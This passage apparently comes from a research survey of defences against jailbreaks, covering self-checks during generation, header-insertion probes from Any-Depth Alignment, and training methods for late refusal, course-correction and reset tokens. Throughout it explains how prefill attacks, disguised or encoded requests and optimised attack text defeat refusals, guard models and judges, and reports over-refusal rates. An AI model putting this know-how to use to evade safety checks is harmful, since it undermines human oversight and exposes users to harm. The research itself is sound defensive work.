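| Language game | Llama | 88.6% | 85.2% | 46.2% |
| Language game | Qwen | 95.8% | 93.2% | 84.8% |

A single check removed most of the harmful replies on HExPHI. The check gives the model another chance to refuse after the prefill. Without a prefill, checks could prevent far fewer harmful replies, since Llama answered only 0.8% of the plain requests in AdvBench even with no checks. Many attacks using disguised requests still succeeded, even when the checks continued to the end of the reply.

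The checks changed scores for school maths, graduate science questions, exam questions and chat summaries by less than one percentage point for both models, with Llama checked to the end and Qwen checked eight times. These ordinary tasks seldom touch on dangerous subjects, so they don't show how often the checks would interrupt an acceptable answer about, say, poisons or computer security.

### What the model writes after going back

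Going back only helps if the model writes something better the second time. *CARE* (Hu, Huang and colleagues, 2025) tested several ways to improve the second attempt. A guard model, separate from the one writing the reply, checks for harm. The user sees the reply as it is written, except for the latest 40 tokens, which the program holds in a buffer. After every 20 new tokens, the guard reads the request and the whole reply so far, including the buffered tokens.

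If the guard finds harm, the program deletes the buffer and returns the model to its earlier internal state. It then shows the model the request and the rejected reply and tells it to write a short self-criticism that begins with an apology. The self-criticism fills the empty buffer and becomes part of the reply, and the model continues from there. The program allows up to five attempts.

With these settings, the guard has two chances to detect a harmful token before the user can see it. If the guard takes about 40 tokens or more to recognize a harmful passage, the beginning of the passage has already left the buffer, and the program can't retract it.

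Hu and colleagues had Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct judge its own draft replies to questions from BeaverTails, a dataset for testing safety. They also measured quality as the share of comparisons in which another model preferred Qwen's reply over GPT-4o's.

| What happens after the rollback | Harmful replies | Quality |
|---|---|---|
| The model simply tries again | 10.1% | 58.3% |
| The reply resumes with a fixed apology | 6.1% | 55.2% |
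| The model writes a self-criticism in its own words | 5.8% | 54.7% |
| The model writes a self-criticism that opens with the apology | 4.5% | 56.0% |

In a pilot run with no intervention, 12.3% of replies were harmful, so trying again achieved little. The fixed apology, which works like a prefill in the safe direction, did much better without any reflection by the model. The self-criticism lowered the rate further, but the prompt had already stated that the request was harmful, so this experiment can't show how much of that further drop came from the model understanding its mistake.

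Users waited an average of 57 tokens, or just over a second at 50 tokens a second. Most of this was the initial wait for the buffer to fill. Hu and colleagues found that a larger buffer was a better use of extra waiting time than more attempts. Larger buffers cut the rate of harmful replies to about 1% at a wait of 120 tokens, while with more attempts the rate levelled off at around 4.5%.

### Why judging might be easier than refraining

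These methods share an argument, which runs roughly as follows:

- A model learns from its training which kinds of text are dangerous, and it can use this knowledge when asked.
- While it writes a reply, other tendencies compete with this knowledge, especially following the user's instructions and staying consistent with the words it has already written.
- A yes-or-no question about the text weakens these tendencies, because the model can call the text harmful without refusing anyone or breaking off its own sentence.
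- A draft can also contain evidence that the request did not, since a disguised request may produce a plainly harmful answer.
- A model should therefore often recognise harm in a draft that it failed to refuse to write.

Ding and colleagues used 500 disguised harmful requests to compare how models judge a request with how they answer it. They asked each model whether the request was harmful, and separately let it respond as usual.

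| Model | Judged the request harmful | Gave a safe reply | Judged it harmful but replied unsafely | Judged it harmless but replied safely |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 67% | 53% | 26.4% | 12.6% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 92% | 35% | 57.2% | 0.6% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 84% | 8% | 78.6% | 2.2% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 100% | 21% | 79.0% | 0% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 99% | 37% | 62.6% | 1.0% |

All five models recognised more of the requests as harmful than they answered safely, and the gap was larger for the larger Llama than for the smaller one. However, every request was harmful, as in many tests of encoded requests, so the scores can't distinguish good judgement from general suspicion. Llama 2's reaction to the spreadsheet answer shows that this is a real problem.

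A judgement also has to affect the reply. Ding and colleagues wrote a prompt, SAGE, that tells the model to analyse the request for hidden harm and refuse if it finds any. (Reasoning models can do something similar in hidden text before they answer.) On a scale from 1 (harmless) to 5, Gemma 2's replies to two kinds of disguised request averaged 4.45 without the prompt and 1 with it. Removing the instructions for analysing the request raised the average to 3.58, and removing the rule for acting on the result instead raised it to 2.05.

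*SELFDEFEND* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) separates answering from checking by running two copies of a model at once. One writes the reply as usual, while the other reads only the request and looks for harm. The program holds the reply back until the second copy answers "No", meaning it found no harm. In three of four configurations, this check added no delay for more than 95% of ordinary requests. However, Wang and colleagues measured delay over the whole reply, so with streaming a user would still wait for the verdict before seeing the first word.

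When GPT-4 both answered the requests and did the checking, the average success rate of ten kinds of attack fell from about 32% to 5%. The system still answered 94.6% of 805 ordinary requests, compared with 97.3% without the check, so GPT-4 wasn't calling everything harmful.

GPT-3.5 gave a very different result. When asked directly to point out harmful parts of a request, it missed 98.2% of a set of manipulative prompts collected online, although it answered only 25.6% of them as ordinary requests. When told to summarise the user's intent first, it missed only 1.5%. Judging the prompts was therefore easier than refraining from answering them only when the question was worded in a way that suited the model.

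Both of these studies had models judge requests, so they don't test whether a draft provides better evidence than the request does. Progressive Self-Reflection comes closer to testing this, because the model judges words it has just written. On HExPHI, a single check after about 32 tokens eliminated 86% of Llama's harmful replies. Phan and colleagues also applied the method to the base version of Llama-3.1-8B, which has no refusal training, and the attack success rate fell from 89.4% to 5.5%. This supports the claim that much of a model's knowledge of harm comes from its general training. *Any-Depth Alignment* examines whether such judgements remain reliable far into a long harmful reply.

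### When the writer and the judge share blind spots

If a model fails to refuse because it doesn't see the harm, asking it to judge its own draft may not help. Phan and colleagues give this as the reason their method did poorly on coding disguises and language games. In such cases the draft may be disguised too, which would make it no easier to judge than the request.

Results from Wang and colleagues allow a rough test of how often GPT-4 fails on the same requests as writer and as judge. When another model repeatedly reworded harmful requests, GPT-4 answered 33% of them as writer and missed 11% as judge. If these failures were independent, about 3.6% of the requests (0.33 × 0.11) would get past both. The actual figure was 10%, so GPT-4 had answered nearly every request that it missed as judge. For harmful requests in Bengali, GPT-4 gave unsafe answers to 7.6% and missed 14.2% as judge. Independent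 failures would let 1.1% through, close to the actual 1.2%. GPT-4 was therefore worse as a judge than as a writer in Bengali, but its judging was still useful because it made different mistakes in each role.

A different model may catch harmful requests that a self-check misses. Phan and colleagues compared their self-checking method with several guard models on Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct. One of these, PromptGuard, reads only the request. It stopped every request disguised as a coding task, while self-checks that continued to the end of the reply left 31.5% of them successful. On HExPHI, PromptGuard lowered the success rate only from 34.9% to 34.6%, while self-checks lowered it to 7.9%. PromptGuard may have been reacting to the unusual format of the coding tasks, in which case it would also block harmless requests written the same way. Still, the two checks together would probably catch more than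 either one alone.

### What the judge should read

A judge that reads the user's request can be misled by it, just as the model writing the reply can. *Self-Evaluation as a Defense Against Adversarial Attacks on LLMs* (Brown, Lin and colleagues, 2024) compared judges that read only the request, only the reply, or both. The first test used attack text designed to mislead only the model writing the reply. The attack succeeded against Vicuna 95% of the time without a judge. The rate fell to nearly zero with almost every judge, whichever of the three arrangements was used.

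The arrangements differed more when the attack text was also designed to mislead the judge. With Vicuna in both roles, the judge correctly judged only 5% of harmful requests when it read the request alone, and 51% when it also read the reply. The system still did slightly better than the writer alone. A judge that reads only the reply never sees the user's text directly, although an attacker can try to influence the reply.

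Attack text can also make a judge too strict. Brown and colleagues added it to harmless requests. When the models read only these altered requests, GPT-4 flagged 68% as unsafe and Llama 3 flagged all of them. Neither model flagged any of the same requests without the added text, so the judges probably caught some attacks by recognising strange text rather than harm.

A judge that reads only the reply avoids these problems but may lack information it needs. A reply of "yes" or a quantity can be harmless after one question and dangerous after another. A harmless reply can also look dangerous. For example, if a user asks for a translation of a threatening letter in order to report it to the police, the translation looks like a threat. Judging a partial reply is harder still, because the sentence that explains the purpose may not have been written yet. RAIN and CARE both show the judge the request,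 which provides this context but also exposes the judge to whatever the user has written.

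## Any-Depth Alignment and the marker that restores refusal

In the self-checks described so far, a program asks the model whether a text is harmful. *Any-Depth Alignment*, which a team from ByteDance and three American universities published in October 2025, replaces that question with the assistant header, the tokens that normally open the model's turn. The program inserts the header into the middle of a reply, and the model often responds by refusing. The team also studied how well models recognise harm at different points in a reply, up to 2,500 tokens in.

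### Refusal once a harmful reply is under way

The experiments needed long harmful texts, which well-trained models seldom write, so the team fine-tuned a GPT model until it answered every harmful request in four public test sets. Its replies averaged more than 3,500 tokens. The team then prefilled the model being tested with the first d tokens of a reply, where d is the depth. That model wrote 50 more tokens, and a program searched them for refusal phrases.

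Without a prefill, the models refused nearly every AdvBench request. A prefill of 25 tokens lowered the refusal rate of several models, including OpenAI's gpt-oss, to below 10%. Claude Sonnet 4's refusal rate fell more slowly but was below 25% at 100 tokens. Struppek, Gleave and Pelrine (2026), in *Exposing the Systematic Vulnerability of Open-Weight Models to Prefill Attacks*, found the same weakness in all 50 open-weight models they tested, and larger models were generally no more robust than smaller ones.

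Most of this seems to come from the ordinary tendency to continue a text. Lyu and colleagues found that a base model becomes more confident after the first few tokens of a harmful reply, just as it does after the first few tokens of a refusal. *Breaking Refusal in the First Half* tested the cause in a base version of Qwen2.5-1.5B by blocking some of its attention, the part of the computation that draws on earlier tokens. Blocking attention to the prefill during the first few new tokens cut the share of harmful continuations from 64% to 25%. Blocking the same amount of attention to other text left it at 64%. This model had no trained refusals to suppress, so the prefill must work largely by giving it something to continue.

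One response is deep alignment, which fine-tunes a model to refuse partway through a harmful reply. It helped at shallow depths, but the average refusal rate fell to about 40% by 500 tokens. Newer training can reach further. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) reports that its method suppressed unsafe tokens 2.7 times as strongly as standard preference training between positions 20 and 100. The ByteDance team argues that such training only moves the point of failure deeper, because someone can always use a longer prefill.

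### Inserting the header again

During refusal training, the model sees the same header before every refusal. The team thinks this ties refusal closely to the header, so another header later in the reply can bring refusal back. In Llama 3.1, the header consists of a marker that ends the previous turn, the word "assistant" between two other markers, and a blank line.

The first version of the method, called Rethinking, works as follows:

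1. The model writes as usual until it reaches a checkpoint, for example every 100 tokens.
2. The program copies the stream, including the stored computation for the text so far, and adds the header to the copy.
3. The model writes up to 20 tokens on the copy.
4. If those tokens contain a refusal, the program sends the refusal to the user and ends the reply. Otherwise it discards the copy, and the original reply continues.

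Rethinking resembles Progressive Self-Reflection, but it uses the header instead of the question about harm. It needs no training, but it depends on how readily the model already refuses. In most of the well-aligned models, it restored refusal rates to above 95% across depths. It did worse in a DeepSeek model with weaker refusal training.

A separate result helps explain why a new header might work where a stronger harm signal would not. *Breaking Refusal in the First Half* added the harmfulness direction to the hidden states of a small Qwen model while it continued a prefill. Adding it over the prefill and about the first seven new tokens restored refusals for 42% of harmful requests, but adding it only over later tokens restored them for 6%, even at double strength. The header may work much later in a response because it gives the model a new beginning, which is where refusals nearly always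 occur.

The team couldn't insert formatting tokens into Claude Sonnet 4's context through Anthropic's API, so they added a second, one-word assistant message after the prefill, which they expected to produce a new header. Refusal rates rose to at least 90% at every depth. Outsiders can't see exactly which tokens the model received, so this is weaker evidence about the header than the results from open models. According to Agno's *Run Claude 4.6+ reliably across Anthropic, Bedrock, Vertex AI, and LiteLLM* (2026), Claude 4.6 and later versions don't support prefilled replies, so no one can repeat the test in this form on those models.

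### Reading the header instead of writing after it

In the second version, the program adds the header to a copy as before, but the model writes nothing. The program takes the hidden state at one header token (the word "assistant" in Llama 3.1, for example), from a layer chosen for each model, and passes it to a linear probe. If the probe classifies the reply as harmful, the program stops it.

The training set contained 20,000 harmless conversations and 10,000 harmful ones. The team cut each reply to 500 tokens and took a reading every 25 tokens, which gave 20 readings per reply and 600,000 in all. The probes were more than 99.5% accurate on another 60,000 readings. A probe that labeled every reading harmless would have been 67% accurate on this mixture.

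Probes that read the last token of the reply, with no header added, were less accurate in every model family. In Llama-3.1-8B, inserting only the word "assistant" worked well, while inserting a line break gave a much weaker signal.

Both versions reuse the computation that the model has already done for the reply. In a model with 8 billion parameters, one probe reading took about 25 milliseconds, roughly the time it takes to write one token, however long the reply was. One reading every 25 tokens therefore adds about 4% to the writing time. Rethinking takes more computation because the model may write 20 extra tokens at each checkpoint, which adds up to 20% more text with checks every 100 tokens and up to 80% more with checks every 25.

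A guard model of the same size took almost 500 milliseconds to read a 10,000-token reply and needed 938 megabytes of extra memory, compared with 2 to 3 megabytes for the probe. This comparison assumes the guard rereads the whole reply at every check. A guard that stored its earlier computation would only have to read the new tokens, though it would still need memory for a second model.

### How recognition changes with depth

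To see how recognition develops, the team took hidden states from Llama-3.1-8B at several depths and plotted them with t-SNE, which maps similar states close together in two dimensions. Immediately after the request, harmful and harmless conversations were mixed together. As the reply grew, the states at the inserted header separated into two clear groups, while those at the last written token became more mixed. The team concludes that the model's awareness of harm increases as the reply gets longer, but that only the header makes it easy to read.

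The map is weaker evidence than the probe results. It compresses thousands of dimensions into two, and the accuracy figures on it come from classifiers that used only those two coordinates. Groups that overlap on such a map may still be easy to separate in the full hidden state. The 99.5% figure comes from full hidden states but combines all depths, so it can't show how much recognition improves between token 25 and token 500.

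The prefill tests don't settle this either, because the probe stopped close to 100% of harmful replies at every depth, leaving almost no room for improvement. The requests were in plain words, so the model had good evidence of harm before the reply began. Any growth with depth should matter more when the request is disguised.

### Comparison at 500 tokens

The team compared both versions with other defences on Gemma-2-9B. For the self-judgement method, they asked the model whether its previous response was harmful, much as Phute and colleagues did. Two guard models, Meta's Llama Guard 4 and IBM's Granite Guardian 3.3, read the request and the harmful text. The first two columns of figures show the share of harmful replies each defence stopped after a 500-token prefill. The last two show false alarms on MMLU and on XSTest, a set of harmless requests that contain alarming words.

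| Defence | AdvBench | HExPHI | MMLU, false alarms | XSTest, false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.4% | 1.3% | 0.2% | 14.0% |
| Deep alignment | 58.1% | 47.0% | 0.3% | 12.8% |
| Self-judgement | 99.2% | 95.0% | 3.4% | 20.6% |
| Llama Guard 4 | 94.6% | 93.0% | 13.2% | 1.3% |
| Granite Guardian 3.3 | 99.6% | 95.6% | 3.1% | 8.6% |
| Header, Rethinking | 90.8% | 79.2% | 0.6% | 6.2% |
| Header, probe | 100.0% | 99.7% | 0.3% | 0.4% |

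Self-judgement still worked 500 tokens into a harmful reply. Gemma could recognise text as harmful when asked, though it almost never stopped writing such text by itself. But Gemma also flagged a fifth of the XSTest conversations, a weakness also seen in earlier self-judgement experiments. Self-judgement failed in reasoning models, which need to write at length before they give a useful answer.

The probe had the best results on harmful text and very few false alarms. Its highest false-alarm rate on seven ordinary benchmarks was 1.8%, on a set of difficult reasoning tasks. In the XSTest column, the 14.0% in the first row counts Gemma's own refusals, while the figures for the probe and the guard models count only the alarms they raised. None of these checks can undo a refusal that the model has already written, so a user of Gemma with the probe would still encounter the model's own refusals.

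### Replies that the models wrote themselves

The prefill tests only approximate self-reading, because the model read text written by another model. Its hidden states depend only on the tokens, so they are the same as if it had written the text itself. But a well-trained model would be very unlikely to write that text. A harmful reply that it did write might be vaguer, or might mix harmful details with warnings, and so could be harder to recognise.

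The probe could have learned something about how an altered GPT model writes, as well as about harm. Its harmful training examples came from the same kind of altered GPT model as the test prefills, while its harmless examples came from two public collections of conversations. The low false-alarm rates don't rule this out, because Gemma wrote the harmless test replies, and a detector of the GPT model's style wouldn't have flagged them either.

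Another experiment is more informative because the models wrote their own replies. The team used four known types of attack, which add text to a harmful request or reword it, and ran each check every 25 tokens. The table gives average attack success rates on 50 AdvBench requests.

| Model | No check | Self-judgement | Granite Guardian | Header, Rethinking | Header, probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
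| Llama-2-7B | 47.0% | 2.0% | 2.5% | 4.5% | 1.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 72.0% | 0.5% | 0.5% | 7.5% | 2.0% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 76.5% | 0.5% | 0.5% | 19.5% | 2.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 95.0% | 62.5% | 0.0% | 31.5% | 5.0% |
| Ministral-8B | 98.0% | 35.0% | 0.0% | 60.0% | 2.0% |

The probe also stopped nearly all of these replies, so it detects more than one model's style. But it lost its lead over Granite Guardian, which did better in four of the five models here and in all five on a second set of requests. The probe may have an advantage on text by the altered GPT model, or Granite Guardian may flag text more readily, as its false alarms on XSTest suggest.

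Fine-tuning Gemma on harmless instructions produced a similar difference. After 50 steps, the deeply aligned version's refusal rate at 100 tokens fell from 90% to 10%, while the probe still caught more than 99% of the prefilled replies after 1,000 steps. But among Gemma's own replies to one kind of attack, the share that got past the probe rose from 2% to 34% after 100 steps and to 50% after 500. Some of those replies may have been harmless, because the test counted an attack as successful whenever no check flagged the reply.

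For the same reason, the experiment can't measure recognition delay. A check that fired at the first checkpoint counted the same as one that fired after several hundred harmful tokens. The team acknowledges that some harmful tokens may reach the user before the reply stops. The four attacks left the replies in readable language, so these results don't extend to encoded requests and replies.

### Whether the header reveals a judgement or prompts a new one

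The team describes the header as a key that unlocks a judgement the model has already made, but the model may instead make the judgement only when it processes the header. In either case, the model computes a new hidden state for the header from the earlier text. The two explanations differ on whether the hidden states of the written tokens already mark the text as harmful or only carry its content, which the model then assesses at the header.

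The team's own evidence is ambiguous. They tracked a set of internal features linked to refusal while Gemma-2 processed a harmful reply. These features were almost inactive throughout the harmful text and became strongly active at the inserted header, which looks like a new response to the header. But the features represent refusal, and earlier experiments found that models can represent harm without any sign of a coming refusal, so Gemma-2 may have already represented the harm before the header. The team also tracked only this one reply, and the tool they used to find the features came from the base version of Gemma-2, not the chat version.

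*HARC* (Chua, Wu and colleagues, 2026) gives better evidence that models register harm as they write. It looked for a harmfulness direction in the hidden states of the reply, and tested roleplay, rewording and requests disguised as code, mainly in Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B. Rewording and code disguises suppressed the harm signal at the end of the request. During the reply, the signal appeared without any inserted header, strongly for roleplay and rewording and more weakly for code. But the main comparison used the token position where each kind of attack gave its clearest signal, which a working check wouldn't know in advance.

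*TrajGuard* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) found a similar pattern in replies that models wrote under attack. At the end of a disguised request, the hidden states were often close to those for harmless requests, but they moved towards the harmful region during the reply. This happened almost at once in Vicuna-7B and took more than 37 tokens in Llama-2-7B.

These results seem to contradict the finding that the last written token becomes less informative with depth. The likely explanation is that the studies read the tokens differently. Liu and colleagues' detector combines eight layers and smooths its readings over eight tokens, and Chua and colleagues found their directions by averaging over the first 32 tokens of the reply. The ByteDance team read one token at one layer. That token might be a comma, a number or half of a chemical name, and much of its hidden state will concern the next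 word. Averaging removes some of this variation.

Inserting a header is another way to remove token variation, because the probe then reads the same token every time. This consistency could explain part of the header's advantage without any special connection to safety. It can't explain the whole advantage, because an inserted line break is also the same every time and gave a weaker signal.

The model has probably registered some of the harm before the header arrives. The header then collects this evidence in one place and gives the model a chance to refuse. It is unclear how much the model reassesses the text at that point. One test would be to remove the harmfulness direction from the written tokens and then insert the header. If refusals still came back, the model would have to be judging the text afresh. The answer matters for safety because a header that only collects earlier judgements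 would help little when the model fails to recognise disguised harm while writing.

### Harm at the end of the request

The mixed states right after the request also need explaining, because other studies found harm clearly represented at that stage. *Breaking Refusal in the First Half* applied a probe to the last token before the reply. The average score was 0.975 for harmful requests that the model answered after a prefill, and 0.055 for harmless requests. The prefill comes after this token, so it cannot change the score.

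Part of the difference is that the probe was given plainly worded requests, while the ByteDance team drew on a collection that includes manipulative ones, written to look harmless. The two-dimensional map may also fail to show a separation that exists in the full hidden states.

The token position at which hidden states are read also matters. At the end of the prompt, after the header, they group by whether the model is about to refuse. Zhao and colleagues examined neighbouring positions and found the grouping by harm only at the last token of the instruction. A harmful request that the model is about to answer can therefore look harmless at the header, although the harm is still readable a few tokens earlier. *Before the Last Token* (Doda, 2026) similarly reports that probes reading only the final token of a prompt missed many disguised requests, even though signs of harm were often visible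 at earlier tokens. Simply taking the strongest signal from any token caught more of these requests but also flagged too many safe prompts.

So a model can represent the harm in a request while the states at the header remain mixed, though this won't be true of every disguise. For the reworded and code-disguised requests in Chua and colleagues' experiments, the harm signal was weak even at the end of the instruction, and the reply gave the model evidence it had not extracted from the request.

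The results for Ministral-8B suggest that the probe detects harm and doesn't just predict refusals, even if the first header mainly reflects whether the model is about to refuse. With Rethinking, which needs an actual refusal, 60% of attacks still succeeded, but only 2% got past the probe. In most of the cases where the model would have continued after a new header, the probe could still identify the reply as harmful from the hidden state at that header.

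## Training a model to break off or discard a reply

In *Refuse Whenever You Feel Unsafe*, Yuan, Jiao and colleagues (2024) sent 800 harmful requests, altered by six kinds of attack, to Meta's LLaMA3-8B-Instruct and recorded where its refusals began. The model refused within the first five tokens 478 times and later than that only twice. The 70-billion-parameter version refused early 441 times and late twice. A program can prompt later refusals by inserting a new assistant header, but it has to keep interrupting the reply. Developers can also train the model to stop by itself when its reply turns harmful, or even to discard what it has written.

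### Refusal as a target at every position

Yuan and colleagues call this pattern refusal position bias. They trace it to the example replies in safety training, where words such as "sorry" come in the first few tokens. They see two problems with it. First, the model has to decide whether to refuse from the request alone, which may contain too little information. In one of their attacks, the model has to complete a piece of code, and the harmful request becomes clear only as the model fills it in. Second, the model never learns how to refuse later in a reply.

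Their remedy, Decoupled Refusal Training, uses 3,000 harmful requests, each with a safe reply and a harmful one. For a request q with safe reply r and harmful reply h, training adjusts the model to reduce

L = −log P(r | q, h_<k) − Σ_t log P("sorry" | q, h_<t).

Here P is the probability the model assigns to the text before the bar, given the text after it. The term h_<t is the part of h before position t, and the sum runs over every position in h.

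The first term trains the model to produce the safe reply after reading the request and the opening of the harmful reply. The length of the opening, k, is random, so the switch to a refusal can come anywhere, but each example contains only one switch. The second term makes "sorry" the correct next token at every position of the harmful reply, so a harmful reply of 200 tokens trains the switch at 200 positions. At the first position there is no harmful text before it, so this term also trains ordinary early refusal.

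Yuan and colleagues applied the method to the base version of LLaMA3-70B and compared it with ordinary safety training. They also tried each term alone. The table gives attack success rates for three of the attacks and the average for all six.

| Training | Disguised as code | Reworded by another model | Presented as text to complete | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary safety training | 86.0% | 76.0% | 95.0% | 70.6% |
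| First term only | 88.0% | 78.0% | 25.0% | 47.3% |
| Second term only | 28.0% | 36.0% | 5.0% | 14.6% |
| Both terms | 21.5% | 24.0% | 4.0% | 8.8% |

Most of the improvement came from the second term. With the first term alone, the model learned to break off harmful text that resembled its training examples but did no better on code, which looks quite different. Yuan and colleagues also trained a model on the same harmful replies with direct preference optimisation (DPO), a method that raises the probability of a preferred reply relative to a rejected one. That did not help with code either, so seeing harmful replies in training isn't enough. With both terms, about a fifth of the requests disguised as code still succeeded, as did about a quarter of those that another model had reworded.

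Average scores for maths, exam questions and general helpfulness hardly changed, at 81.4 compared with 81.9. But the share of harmless XSTest requests that the model refused rose from 18.8% to 64.0%. One likely reason is that the second term trains the model to say "sorry" even after the first few words of a harmful reply, which may be the same as those of a harmless one. Adding 200 XSTest examples to the training brought the refusal rate back to 18.0% on the remaining examples, and the average attack success rate rose to 13.2%. Since the added examples came from the same collection as the test, over-refusal on other kinds of harmless request may have fallen less.

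### Recovery examples and course-correction

Qi and colleagues reached a similar diagnosis at about the same time. They describe an extreme case in which training lowers the probability of a harmful answer's first word to zero but leaves every later word certain once the first is in place. The whole answer then has zero probability, so the model passes any ordinary test. Prefilling just the first word would still make the model produce the rest.

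The proposed remedy, deep alignment, trains the model on safety recovery examples, in which a refusal follows the opening of a harmful answer, often in the middle of a sentence. This is close to the first term of Decoupled Refusal Training. The harmful opening is between 1 and 100 tokens long in half of the examples and absent in the other half. The recovery examples have a weight of 0.2 in the loss. The other 0.8 goes to ordinary instructions with the original model's answers, which keeps the rest of the model's behaviour from drifting.

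This training used only 256 harmful requests. It cut the success rate of 5-token harmful prefills against Llama-2-7B-Chat from 42.1% to 2.8%, and of 40-token prefills from 57.0% to 4.5%, though much longer prefills weaken the effect. It also helped against attacks without a prefill, cutting the success rate of computer-optimised text added to AdvBench requests from 65.6% to 19.0%. When Yuan and colleagues tested the same approach on LLaMA3-70B, 25.0% of text-completion attacks succeeded, the same rate as with their own first term.

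Random openings may miss the places where a model most needs training. Lyu and colleagues therefore propose searching for the point where the current model most strongly favours a harmful continuation, and they train the model to return to the refusal from there.

In *Course-Correction*, Xu, Cai and colleagues (2024) used rankings to teach the model that an early correction is better than a late one, which neither of these methods does. For each of 50,000 harmful requests, they collected six replies. The best was safe throughout, and the worst was harmful throughout. The other four began harmfully and switched to a correction after roughly one, two, three or four fifths of the harmful text, with earlier corrections ranked higher. Six replies make 15 pairs, which gave 750,000 pairs for training with DPO.

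Xu and colleagues first measured how well ten open models could already correct themselves. They gave each model a harmful request with the first 10 to 80 tokens of a harmful reply, and had it write 20 continuations of up to 32 tokens each. LLaMA3-Instruct 8B corrected itself in 96% of these continuations, although Yuan and colleagues saw it refuse late only twice. Xu and colleagues used plainly worded requests, whereas in the attacks the model could still see the wording that had prevented an early refusal, which probably continued to have an effect. Xu and colleagues also used GPT-4o to decide what counted as a correction, which is a looser standard than a search for refusal words. Model size was a poor guide to this ability, since Qwen2 7B corrected itself 85% of the time and Qwen2 72B only 18%.

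Training raised the rate for Llama2-Chat 7B from 62% to 83%. It also cut the success rate of computer-optimised attack text from 71% to 39%, and that of requests written in a cipher from 75% to 50%. The success rates of two other attacks, which use fluent and persuasive wording, fell by only two percentage points each. The pattern was similar for Qwen2 7B, where one of these fluent attacks still succeeded 97% of the time.

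### Discarding the reply and starting again

A model that corrects itself still leaves the harmful opening in the reply. Zhang, Chi and colleagues (2024), in *Backtracking Improves Generation Safety*, added a special token, [RESET], to the vocabulary. When the model produces this token, it begins a new reply, and a program later removes the old one. The model can still read the old reply while it writes the new one, which may help it avoid the same mistake.

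Training has two stages. In supervised fine-tuning, the loss for each harmful request is

L = −log P(reset, r | q, h_<k) − log P(r | q),

with the same letters as before. The first term resembles that of Decoupled Refusal Training, except that the reset token comes before the safe reply. The second trains the model to give the safe reply straight away. To choose k, Zhang and colleagues cut the harmful reply at random places until the guard model Llama Guard 2 judged the opening unsafe. This way the model practises resetting only where there is some evidence of harm.

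This stage alone achieved little, because the trained Llama-3-8B reset on only 0.2% of the harmful test requests. The second stage uses DPO with two kinds of pair:

- To encourage resets, the preferred reply is an unsafe opening followed by a reset and a safe reply. The rejected one is the complete unsafe reply.
- To discourage needless resets, the preferred reply is safe from beginning to end. The rejected one is the opening of that safe reply, followed by a reset and an unsafe reply.

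After this stage, 1.5% of Llama-3-8B's replies to 1,033 harmful requests were unsafe, compared with 5.2% for the same model trained on the same data without resets. (The abstract gives 6.1% as the starting rate, but in the results table 6.1% is the rate for Gemma-2-2B with resets, down from 10.8%.) The difference was larger when the model picked its tokens at random according to their probabilities. Over ten attempts at each request, the model without resets wrote at least one unsafe reply to 66% of the requests, compared with 16% for the model with resets.

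The model reset on 49.9% of the harmful requests, far more often than it needed to. If it would otherwise have answered unsafely about as often as the model without resets, roughly nine in ten resets discarded acceptable text. In one case the model declined, reset, and then declined again at greater length. The second kind of training pair may be partly responsible, because its rejected reply ends in unsafe text. The model can learn to avoid that ending without learning that the reset was unnecessary. Zhang and colleagues mention a pair whose rejected reply has a safe ending after the needless reset, which would have taught this directly, but they did not try it.

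On these requests, resets delayed the first useful token by an average of one second and reduced useful tokens per second by about 12%. Making the reset token slightly less probable removed most of this slowdown with little loss of safety. On ordinary requests the model almost never reset, and its speed barely changed.

Attacks show more clearly where the method works. The table compares the two versions of Llama-3-8B.

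| Attack | Success without resets | Success with resets | Replies with a reset |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prefill | 85.0% | 2.6% | 98.9% |
| Computer-optimised text | 62.5% | 16.5% | 69.0% |
| Text optimised to prevent resets as well | 73.0% | 21.0% | 36.5% |
| Long prompts in natural language | 84.0% | 37.0% | 84.5% |

Zhang and colleagues designed the third attack to defeat resets, but it did little better than ordinary optimised text. An attacker has to keep the reset token improbable at every position, and the model can reset at any position the attacker misses. The long prompts did better. They resemble the manipulative prompts that people write by hand and are unlike anything in the training data.

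The last row also includes replies in which the model reset and then wrote something harmful again. Only 15.5% of the replies in that row had no reset, so this kind of failure accounts for at least 21.5 of the 37 percentage points. The model had detected the problem, but the manipulative prompt was still there when it started over. A product could avoid this by sending a fixed refusal whenever the model resets, an option Zhang and colleagues mention. Because so many resets are needless, that would turn some acceptable answers into refusals.

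### The conflict with streaming

Zhang and colleagues discard the cancelled text once the reply is complete. If a product streams the reply, the user has already read that text, and the product can only clear it from the screen.

To keep discarded text from the user altogether, the product has to hold back the whole reply, even a harmless beginning, because the model might still reset later. Somebody with an ordinary question would wait for the full answer even if the model never resets. The one-second delay in the experiments is therefore a best case. It measures the time to the first token that survives, and a product can identify that token only when the reply ends.

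A buffer of recent tokens, like the one CARE uses for rollback without training, fully protects the user only if the model resets before the first harmful token leaves the buffer. A later reset still stops the harmful text from continuing, but the user can copy whatever has already appeared.

### Deleting only the faulty passage

Resetting also discards good text when only a small part of the reply is bad, such as one offensive comment in several pages of correct code. Sel, Li and colleagues (2025), in *BSAFE*, trained models to replace only the faulty passage. After writing a faulty passage, the model produces a special token that marks a correction, repeats the passage word for word, produces a second special token, writes a replacement and continues the reply. Different safety policies have their own tokens, so an operator can make corrections for one policy more or less likely. A medical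 researcher, for instance, could switch off the rule against medical information and keep the others.

The test gave the model 100 replies to continue, each of which began helpfully and then drifted into toxic text. Gemma 2 9B continued harmfully in 52% of cases after ordinary instruction training, 45% with a reset method and 9% with BSAFE. It isn't clear what the reset method was, because Sel and colleagues credit it to Qi and colleagues, whose training contains no reset token. The test replies also had the same form as BSAFE's 128,000 training examples. Apart from prefills, Sel and colleagues tested only attacks that fine-tune the model.

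The special tokens can also help protect a model during later fine-tuning. Qi and colleagues found that six training steps on harmful examples raised the attack success rate for Llama-2-7B-Chat from 1.5% to 87.9%, mostly by changing the first few tokens of the reply. Sel and colleagues restricted changes at every position where the original model gave the correction tokens a combined probability above 1%. After they fine-tuned Gemma 2 9B on 100 harmful examples with this restriction, 7.7% of prefill attacks on HExPHI succeeded, compared with 80.3% when the restriction covered only the first few tokens. This could help a company that lets customers fine-tune its models, but people who fine-tune an open model themselves can leave the restriction out.

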